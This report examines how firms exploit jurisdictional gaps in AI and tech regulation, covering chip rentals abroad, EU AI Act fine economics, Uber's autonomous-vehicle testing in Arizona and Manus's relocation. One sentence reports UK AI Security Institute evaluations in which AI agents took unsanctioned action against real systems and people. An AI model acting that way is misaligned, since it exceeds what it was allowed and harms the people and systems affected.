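# How actors exploit jurisdictional gaps in AI oversight and enforcement

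## Jurisdiction, regulators and the gaps between them

National governments, the European Union, individual US states, and agencies that each oversee one sector, such as medicine or banking, all regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Each has power over only some people, places or products. Companies and criminals can sometimes arrange their activities so that no authority has power over them.

US export rules bar ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are among the most powerful AI processors. But ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of them in Malaysia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would run the chips, and ByteDance would rent their processing power remotely.

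ByteDance could not have avoided US export controls by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to supply such chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, as BIS (2026) repeated in guidance in May 2026. The law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this applies even if the buyer is in Malaysia or Singapore. Renting chips from Aolani did not trigger the requirement, because Aolani was not a Chinese company and its customers never owned the chips. Aolani said that it complied fully with the export rules. For years, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according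 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The three powers of a state

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. A chapter for US judges, the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), lists them as the power to prescribe (to make law that applies to given people or conduct), to adjudicate (to bring them before a court) and to enforce (to compel obedience or punish disobedience).

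States can easily make laws that apply beyond their borders. A state may make rules for its own nationals anywhere, and in some cases for foreigners who harm its nationals or its vital interests. For AI, the most useful basis for such laws is the effect of conduct inside the state. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement of foreign relations law, excerpted on the casebook site H2O, international law recognises a state's power to make law for conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory". France and the EU therefore have grounds to regulate a Texas company whose software screens job applicants in Lyon.

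A state's power to enforce its laws is far more tightly bound to territory than the reach of the laws themselves. The classic statement of this difference is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey needed specific permission in international law to try him. The court disagreed, and Turkey could try Demons because he had come to Turkey. In the text that WorldCourts publishes, the judges left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to acts abroad, but held that the first and foremost restriction on a state is that it may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory without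 a rule that permits it.

A legislature can pass a law that applies to people abroad, but enforcing it may require someone to search an office or seize a server there. Under international law, police may investigate or make arrests in another country only if that country consents. The American Society of International Law notes that a US court may have full authority over a defendant and still be unable to take the defendant's property abroad to satisfy its judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) describes the same limit in criminal cases, where many US offences cover conduct overseas but investigators need the host country's agreement and, preferably, its help.

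A court's power to hear a case falls somewhere between the two. US courts generally require a defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court blocked claims against a multinational over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas. An AI developer with no office, staff or customers in a country may never have to defend a case there.

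Extraterritorial scope is the application of a law to conduct or companies outside the territory of the authority that made it. Enforcement reach is that authority's practical ability to investigate, fine or stop someone. The EU's AI Act has a very wide scope. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, it covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and also systems whose outputs people use within the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Whether a regulator can collect it depends on whether the company has assets in Europe or sales there that it wants to keep. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that domestic rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there. That seems right about enforcement, but it understates the AI Act's legal scope.

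### Four kinds of seam

A jurisdictional seam is a place where one authority's power ends and no other authority effectively takes over. A seam can exist even where a country has a statute, if nobody is there to apply it. There must also be a binding rule on at least one side, because otherwise a company has no rule to escape by moving. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

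The most familiar gaps are those between countries. According to *Beyond Training*, even the strongest domestic measures miss foreign providers that do not sell into the country and state-level operators that host models themselves instead of using a commercial platform.

Gaps can open between states of the same federation. California's AI laws apply to any company that makes an AI system accessible to Californians, wherever it has its headquarters, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Utah has disclosure duties, an AI policy office, and agreements that temporarily relax the rules for companies running pilots. Someone in a third state may have neither set of protections. If the federal government were to override state AI laws without replacing their duties, the gap would cover the whole country.

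**Between sectoral agencies.** A chatbot that discusses symptoms might be a medical device, a consumer product or a source of information, and a different body oversees each. Small changes in design can move a product from one category to another. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, relay an argument that makers of medical software can sometimes escape US device rules by having a health professional receive the software's output. Licensing bodies then oversee the professional, but it is unclear who oversees the software.

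**Between layers of the AI supply chain.** One company makes the chips, another rents them out through a cloud service, a third trains a model and a fourth builds an application on it. Rules often apply to just one of these layers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies as relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. Existing duties fall mostly on the companies that deploy, buy or host AI (the application layer). Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated.

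Placing the duties there is awkward because a model's ability to produce sexual imagery of children, the example Schwab and colleagues use, depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles long before any application exists. Their study is a working draft that counts provisions, so it can show where the law is missing but not how well anyone enforces the provisions that exist.

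A single arrangement can involve more than one gap. ByteDance's plan crossed a national border and also moved from the chip layer, where US law controlled chip sales, to the cloud layer, where the same chip was offered as a service.

### Three reasons nobody acts

Sometimes no authority has the power to require an evaluation. In a jurisdiction without a binding evaluation duty, even a well-staffed and worried regulator may be unable to order a developer to do one, and only new law can change that.

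Sometimes several authorities have the power to act, and each waits for another to do so. If an AI companion app damaged teenagers' health, a health regulator, a consumer agency and a data protection authority could all open a case, but each could reasonably think it belonged to one of the others. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies they mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. This makes such doubt about responsibility likely, but it does not prove that any of them failed to act on a case. Inaction leaves few records, so this is probably the hardest of the three causes to document.

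Companies can also fall under too many jurisdictions rather than too few. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) rates the extraterritorial claims of the EU, the US and China as incompatible, and finds no international mechanism to resolve the conflict. A company subject to these competing claims may end up choosing which one to disobey.

Sometimes a regulator has jurisdiction over an actor but cannot reach them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes acknowledged this limit in 1911, when he wrote for the US Supreme Court that a state may punish someone for harm caused from outside, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". Widening the law's scope does not help in such cases. The regulator needs a treaty, a cooperative host country, or a company within its reach on which the offender depends.

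### Arbitrage, shopping, avoision, evasion and loopholes

The following practices differ in whether they are legal and in who could stop them, though journalists tend to call them all "loopholes".

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory arbitrage | Arranging an activity so that a lighter set of rules applies, while its substance stays the same | A company that may not buy a chip rents it in another country, where the rules allow this |
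| Regulator shopping | Choosing among several authorities that could each supervise the same activity | A firm that lends by algorithm seeks its charter from the bank supervisor with the lightest touch on automated decisions |
| Avoision | Conduct that obeys the letter of a law and defeats its purpose | A firm has an employee wave through every output, so that its system arguably no longer counts as autonomous |
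| Evasion | Breaking the law, usually while hiding it | A buyer uses a shell company to conceal its Chinese parent |
| Ordinary loophole | A gap in the wording of one law, which its own author can close | A manufacturer designs a chip to fall just under an export limit |

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares arbitrage to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. The comparison fits the chip case well. It fits online services less well, because the merchants still had to bring their cargo ashore somewhere, while a model's answers can reach customers in the country whose rules the provider is avoiding without any physical delivery. Marwala also warns of a race to the bottom among countries, but supports this with argument rather than measurement.

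The word "avoision" needs more care, because people can disagree about whether conduct is avoision or sensible legal planning. Yew and colleagues use three tests: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense compared with simply complying. They developed these tests for the EU AI Act and acknowledge finding little documented avoision of it so far. Most of their cases are hypotheses, supported by precedents from other fields.

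The same trade can involve both arbitrage and evasion. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, published in August 2026, describes the growing risks of renting compute in Southeast Asia. Renting was mostly lawful at the time because US regulations centred on physical goods crossing borders, but it was unlawful to hide the real owner behind a shell company or smuggle the chips into China. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was training on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centres. The rules also change over time, so a rental deal that counted as arbitrage in October 2026 may need a licence today, and going ahead without one would be a violation.

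An ordinary loophole is the easiest of these gaps to fix because the authority that created it can close it alone. The US first limited exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with versions that fell just below the thresholds. BIS did not need any foreign government's agreement to tighten the rules a year later, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, records that it did so expressly to close loopholes.

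### Who oversees AI in December 2026

The **European Union** has the broadest law. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the Act prohibits a few uses such as social scoring, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. General-purpose models have their own rules. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those models, and national authorities handle most other systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, describes its implementation as repeatedly delayed, and the EU amended the Act in 2026, so the original dates are a poor guide to which duties apply today.

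The **United States** has no general federal AI statute. BIS controls chip exports, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission apply older laws to AI in their fields. States have gone further, and California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties concerning catastrophic risk on developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A federal executive order signalled an intention to override state AI laws, and *Who Governs the Machine?* described their status in April 2026 as uncertain until the courts rule.

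The **United Kingdom** has relied mainly on its existing sectoral regulators, an approach its government set out in 2023. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

**China** regulates AI as part of its wider control of the internet, and the Cyberspace Administration of China takes the lead. The country's Cybersecurity Law has had extraterritorial reach since 1 January 2026, according to *Who Governs the Machine?*.

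Developers in the US and China build most of the strongest models. Schwab and colleagues write that nearly every other government has to deal with models from "companies it cannot license or tax".

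## When it pays to exploit a gap

A company gains from a gap between two regulators only if using it costs less than obeying the stricter regulator. Moving staff and contracts abroad costs money, customers may not follow, and that regulator may still fine the company. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats this choice as part of a game between governments and technology companies, in which each side tries to anticipate the other's next move.

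### A game in three moves

The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate a technology it considers harmful. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where enforcement is cheapest because it already has police, inspectors and information there.

Companies facing strict rules can comply, leave the market, or move the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to sell to customers in the original one. Lancieri and colleagues call this last option evasion, but "regulatory arbitrage" is the better term for most of it because it need not break any law. The cost depends heavily on the product and is lowest for digital services. Online casinos have long served countries that ban them. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the US, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence, and Europeans could then search the scans without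 Google having copied anything in the EU.

In the third move, the government either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its law abroad. After a US appeals court ruled that the FBI could not compel Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US companies to produce data wherever they keep it. The US government likewise extended its chip controls from sales to many rentals.

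Because companies can foresee the third move, some comply from the start. Lancieri and colleagues think this partly explains why arbitrage seems relatively rare even among digital firms, though they give examples rather than a count. The game can end with no regulation, general compliance, companies leaving, or a mixed outcome. Jurisdictional gaps last longest in the mixed outcome, where some companies comply, others get away with not complying, and the government tolerates it.

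### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Extending a law abroad can defeat arbitrage, but most laws still stop at the border because other governments can extend theirs too. A company may then owe conflicting duties to several governments and be unable to escape any of them by moving. It has to pay lawyers to understand each set of rules, and it has to build separate versions of its product and perhaps split its users between them. Products become worse or more expensive, and some companies pull out.

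Governments therefore face a trade-off. Rules that apply only domestically encourage arbitrage, while rules that also apply abroad add to fragmentation, which splits the world market into national markets with incompatible requirements.

Companies can make arbitrage harder to resist by sharing the gains with the host country. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar incentives. In a shorter article for ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues read a January 2025 US executive order, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation of a similar kind.

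They expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments now treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. That forecast is plausible, but the model contains no measured quantities. We can use it to identify what each side considers, but not to determine which consideration matters more in a given case.

### The break-even chance

The company's side of the game can be written as a simple rule. Exploiting a gap pays when

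*C* > *M* + *L* + *p* × *S*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, *M* is the cost of moving, and *L* is the profit on sales that the company loses by moving. *S* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that a regulator both imposes it and collects it. Rearranging gives the break-even chance:

*p*\* = (*C* − *M* − *L*) / *S*

If the company thinks its real chance of paying is below *p*\*, it gains by moving.

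Suppose a company is spending €2 million on software that ranks job applicants, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. Compliance costs 17% of that, or €340,000. Moving the work to a subsidiary outside the EU costs €100,000 and loses the company no European customers, so *L* is zero. The Act still covers the company, so it could still be fined.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million. Dividing €240,000 by €30 million gives a break-even chance of 0.8%, so the move makes financial sense only if the company believes its chance of paying that fine is less than 1 in 125.

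Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) face whichever of the two amounts is *lower*. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, that is €300,000, and the break-even chance rises to 80%. Exploiting the gap would still pay on average even if regulators fined three out of every four such firms and collected the fines in full.

The lower cap protects small firms from ruinous fines, but it also removes most of the deterrent. In 2026 the EU extended it to "small mid-caps", firms that have recently outgrown the SME category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for these breaches fell from €15 million to €3 million, which raises the break-even chance in this example from 1.6% to 8%. Developers of general-purpose models come under a separate article, which lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the AI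 Act Service Desk's *Article 101*.

These are maximum fines, and authorities must consider the gravity of the breach, the company's size and any money it gained. If the large company expected to pay only a tenth of the maximum, its break-even chance would be 8% instead of 0.8%. Companies also do not face this choice yet, because the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other products.

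### What compliance is likely to cost

The 17% figure comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the Act. The researchers added up the cost of the staff time and purchases needed to meet five requirements, including documentation, human oversight and accuracy testing. For a reference system worth €170,000, this came to €29,277 a year, or 17%. Many companies already do some of this work, and accounting for that lowered the estimate to 11%.

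Applying the percentage to a €2 million project assumes that testing and paperwork cost twelve times as much for a system that costs twelve times as much, which may not be true. If the cost stayed at €29,277 a year, the company would need more than three years to recover the €100,000 it spent on moving.

CEPS, the think tank that conducted the study with two partners, has objected to careless uses of the 17% figure. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the figure applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. It separately puts the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures that providers of high-risk systems must have, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing and €71,400 a year to maintain.

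Estimates from critics of the Act are higher. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, put the cost for a typical smaller firm at up to €400,000. CEPS suspects that Mueller added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, and an EU official called the claim false, according to Tech Monitor. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers. Yew and colleagues cite both the 17% and the €400,000 to explain why firms might look for ways around the Act, so the incentive they describe is near the upper end of what many firms would face.

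The table shows how much the disagreement matters if moving still costs €100,000 and loses no sales.

| Compliance cost | Break-even chance, turnover €10 million | Break-even chance, turnover €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| €220,000 (11% of the project) | 40% | 0.4% |
| €340,000 (17% of the project) | 80% | 0.8% |
| €400,000 (Mueller's figure) | 100% | 1% |
| €600,000 (The Parliament Magazine's upper figure) | Above 100%: the fine cannot deter | 1.7% |

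Whether the small company would gain by moving depends on the disputed costs. If they exceed €400,000, it would gain even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The dispute makes little difference to whether the large company would gain.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there are no accounts from companies that have complied with them to settle the dispute. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council concede that the burden is "heavier than expected" and blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

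More companies may also face these costs than the Commission assumed. It expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and then human reviewers to assess 628 German AI start-ups. Of those it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if even one of its products was, which raises the share.

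### Losing the market, or being out of reach

The example so far assumes that the company keeps all its customers. Losing €240,000 of profit would cancel the gain from moving. If moving meant giving up European sales that earned it €50 million a year, the company would lose heavily even if no regulator ever acted. A regulator that can shut a company out of a large market therefore has more power over it than the fine alone would suggest.

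This gives companies a reason to move the AI system while keeping their customers. Yew and colleagues describe a hypothetical arrangement in which models run outside the EU and deliver their results to a person who is also outside the EU, whose decision then affects people in Europe. The company could argue that nobody in the EU had used an AI output. Whether a court would accept this argument is uncertain.

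A company that openly leaves a market owes no fine, so it only has to compare the cost of complying with the profit it would give up. Apple and Meta have held back AI models from Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues quote the explanation that European regulation was too "unpredictable". For such companies, the cost of complying includes the risk of misjudging what the law requires, a risk the estimates above leave out.

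The calculation also changes if the regulator is unlikely to collect the fine. Suppose the large company has a 10% chance of being fined. If it has offices and bank accounts in Europe, it will almost certainly have to pay, and 10% is far above its break-even chance of 0.8%. If it has no assets there and the regulator has only a 5% chance of collecting, the chance that it pays a fine falls to 0.5%, which is below break-even, so moving is worthwhile.

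For a company entirely out of reach, *p* is close to zero, and the size of the fine hardly matters because nobody would collect it. The regulator would have to raise *L* instead, for example by blocking the service or pressing local partners to drop it. Lancieri and colleagues note that governments can block gambling sites, but that doing so is difficult and has side effects.

Lawful arbitrage breaks no rule, so it carries no penalty and pays whenever *C* is greater than *M* + *L*. The government's remedy is to change the law, as in the third move of the game. The company's main risk is that it pays to move and the new rule then applies to it anyway.

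The formula assumes that companies care only about money. Some will comply because their customers insist on it, they fear for their reputation, or their managers think they should. The break-even chance therefore measures the financial incentive to exploit a gap but doesn't predict whether a company will do so.

### Measuring what a rule loses

The break-even chance concerns a single company. A government also needs to know how much of its rule's effect disappears when many companies make the same calculation. Leakage is the share of a rule's effect that is cancelled by more of the same activity outside the rule:

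leakage = increase outside the rule / decrease inside the rule

Suppose a country requires safety tests before a company releases a companion chatbot. Domestic companies cut their untested releases from 100 a year to 40, while foreign companies that serve the same users but are not covered by the rule increase theirs from 20 to 35. The foreign increase of 15 offsets a quarter of the domestic decrease of 60, so leakage is 25% and the rule still reduces untested releases by 45 a year. At 100% leakage, the total number of untested releases would not fall.

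The ratio should count only the increase that the rule caused. If foreign releases would have grown by 10 anyway, the rule caused only 5 of the additional releases, and leakage was about 8%. Economists have estimated leakage for bank regulation, where supervisors' records allow such comparisons. For AI, even the starting number of untested products would often be a guess. A count of products can also mislead about harm, because the developers with the most to gain from avoiding a safety test may be the ones whose products would fail it.

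### When strict rules spread instead

Companies sometimes follow a strict rule everywhere, even where it is not required. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995, after states that had adopted California's tougher limits on car emissions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect" for EU rules. Other governments may copy the law, or companies may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules. Apple put USB-C sockets on its new iPhones worldwide after the EU required them, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere.

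Bradford lists five conditions, which Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and resources to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict standards.
- Companies cannot escape by moving the thing that the rule regulates.
- Making separate versions costs more than making one strict version for everyone.

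The EU clearly has the market and has shown that it prefers strict rules. Its capacity is less certain, because national authorities were late in setting up their part of the AI Act. The last two conditions are the most doubtful for AI. Although European customers cannot easily move, developers can move training abroad, and Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers it there.

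The cost of separate versions depends on which part of the product a rule affects. Josephson estimates that rules on training data are about 80% likely to spread, because developers choose data early and retraining a large model for one market is expensive. The estimate is only about 20% for rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, partly because a developer could save a copy of the model before it crossed the threshold and sell that copy in the strict market. These percentages are one person's judgement, made before the EU adopted the AI Act. The lower estimate also reflected Josephson's view that there was little public will to regulate large models, but California has since enacted a law that uses a compute threshold.

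Companies can vary many features of an AI service by region much more easily than they can vary a phone. They can change a filter, a warning or a whole feature according to where the user appears to be, while running the same model for everyone. The models that Apple and Meta withheld from Europe remained available elsewhere. The FII Institute's opinion article *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches and a third said they had removed features to comply. The AI Act cannot fully explain these answers, because the UK is outside the EU, but they are consistent with companies already dividing the market by region.

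Lancieri and colleagues have a different reason to doubt that Europe's AI rules will become the global standard. Few governments cared which charging socket a phone had, but many care a great deal about who controls AI and may push companies towards their own standards.

A legal duty can change a company's product everywhere or only where the duty applies, depending on how the company meets it. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The law's preamble mentions cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A developer that cleans its data would probably sell the resulting model everywhere, since training another one would be expensive, but one that relies on a filter could switch it on for users in Lyon and leave it off for everyone else.

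## Moving companies and tests to more permissive places

A company can move the activity that a rule covers instead of changing its product for users in one place. It can move its legal seat, staff, road tests, training runs or product launches, and the costs of these moves vary widely.

A company's legal seat is the cheapest part of it to move because it exists largely on paper. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* lists Tesla and SpaceX among the companies that have left Delaware for Texas, and Dropbox among those leaving for Nevada. The seat determines which state's company law governs a firm's dealings with its shareholders. It often doesn't affect which AI rules apply, since laws such as California's cover anyone who offers a system to the state's residents.

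A company can easily move a training run to any data centre with enough chips and electricity, and its engineers don't have to relocate. A product launch is also easy to move, though the company gives up early sales in the market it skips. Road tests of self-driving cars are harder to move because the company has to ship cars, hire drivers and map new streets, and some of what it learns in Phoenix will be of little use in San Francisco.

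Host governments have reasons to invite such moves. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from franchise taxes on companies, according to Inference Magazine, and a test centre brings jobs. But a state that invites experimental cars puts its own residents at risk, whereas much of the harm from Ireland's light regulation fell on other EU countries.

### Uber leaves California

Since 2014, California has required a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Companies had to train their test drivers, show that they could pay for damage, and report collisions and "disengagements", times when control had to pass from the software to the driver for safety. By December 2016, twenty companies held permits covering 130 vehicles.

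On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that because its cars needed a person to monitor them, they were closer to ordinary cars with driver assistance than to autonomous vehicles. The California DMV's chief counsel replied the same day that the service was illegal but would have been allowed with a permit (letter reprinted in Quartz, *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars*, 2016). Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the next day Uber sent them to Arizona.

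Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been courting Uber on social media. "California may not want you, but we do," he said in a statement quoted in VOA's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016), which also described the invitation as economic development. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing".

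By the break-even formula, Uber's choice looks odd, because complying should have cost less than shipping a fleet to another state. The DMV said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours once it had a complete application, according to *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016).

Uber may have cared more that the permit would have required it to concede that its cars were autonomous and to report their disengagements every year. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention. Cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, averaged about 5,600 miles in California, according to Carolyn Said's *Uber Won't Renew Driverless Permit in California After Fatal Crash*. Uber denied that the reporting duty influenced its later withdrawal from California. The figures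 date from more than a year after the move, so they are weak evidence of Uber's motives in 2016.

Uber soon returned to California. In March 2017 it accepted a state permit for two cars and 48 drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* (2017). A year later it had about 20 cars in San Francisco. California's DMV had unusual power over the company because it controlled the registrations that the cars needed to use public roads. The DMV ended Uber's unpermitted tests there within about a week, but it could not stop Uber from testing without a permit in Arizona.

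### The death in Tempe

By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

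The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the human operator to step in. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

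The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The agency also listed as factors the actions of the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department.

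Arizona had hardly any oversight of self-driving car tests. Ducey's 2015 executive order allowed testing without an application and set up an oversight committee. The committee met only twice, and neither it nor the state's transport and public safety departments collected any safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. Uber submitted nothing because its cars had operators.

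Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But in November 2019 the NTSB found that Arizona had not changed its requirements, and that any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

It is much less clear that the woman would have lived if Uber had accepted California's rules in 2016. Uber was already in Arizona before the dispute. In August 2016, one of its executives emailed Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, as 12 News found through a public records request. Arizona law did not require either of them to tell the public, according to CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny*. Uber would probably have been testing around Phoenix in 2018 whatever happened in San Francisco.

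California's permit might not have prevented such a crash either. It required trained operators who actively monitored the car, and Uber had already trained this operator for three weeks and forbidden phone use. At the time of the crash, Uber was also testing in San Francisco with California's approval. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's testing rules improved safety, and a single fatal crash is too little evidence to show whether they did.

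The case is better evidence of how little Arizona's officials could know about Uber's testing. They had no application or reports to review, so nothing would have alerted them that Uber had cut its crews from two operators per car to one. The NTSB recommended that the state require each developer to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before any test. Such a review might have caught the problem in Tempe, depending on how closely the reviewers looked.

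### What permissive states require in 2026

Pennsylvania, where Uber had also tested without state guidance, reacted faster than Arizona. Its transport department published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. To get a permit to test above 25 mph, a developer must put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. The permit is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had one by 2019. Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, with two operators per car on a one-mile loop.

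Arizona still competes on light regulation. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, a September 2025 presentation by Abruzzo of the state's transport department, lists "Regulatory Environment" among Arizona's attractions. The state now has a statute that lets fully autonomous vehicles operate without a licensed human driver. A 2026 bill in the Arizona Legislature, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, would amend the statute to require companies to keep at least twelve months of driving data and to require performance tests involving vulnerable road users, according to BillTrack50. The last action BillTrack50 records on the bill is a second reading in January 2026.

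Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially in vehicles without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out the terms. A company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe state if the system fails. The authorisation is free and never expires, but the department can restrict, suspend or revoke it if a vehicle endangers the public. The state has also opened a public complaint process, announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

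Texas officials can now withdraw permission to operate driverless cars, although they rely mainly on the company's own word when granting it. The requirement would not have covered Uber's car in Tempe, because it had a person behind the wheel. Arizona's 2018 order also imposed extra duties only for cars without a driver, although the Tempe crash showed that a distracted driver provides little protection.

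### Manus and the reach of a home state

Unlike Uber, which moved some cars between two states of one country, Manus moved its whole company out of China. The Chinese government still undid the company's sale.

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion and said Manus would shut down its operations in China.

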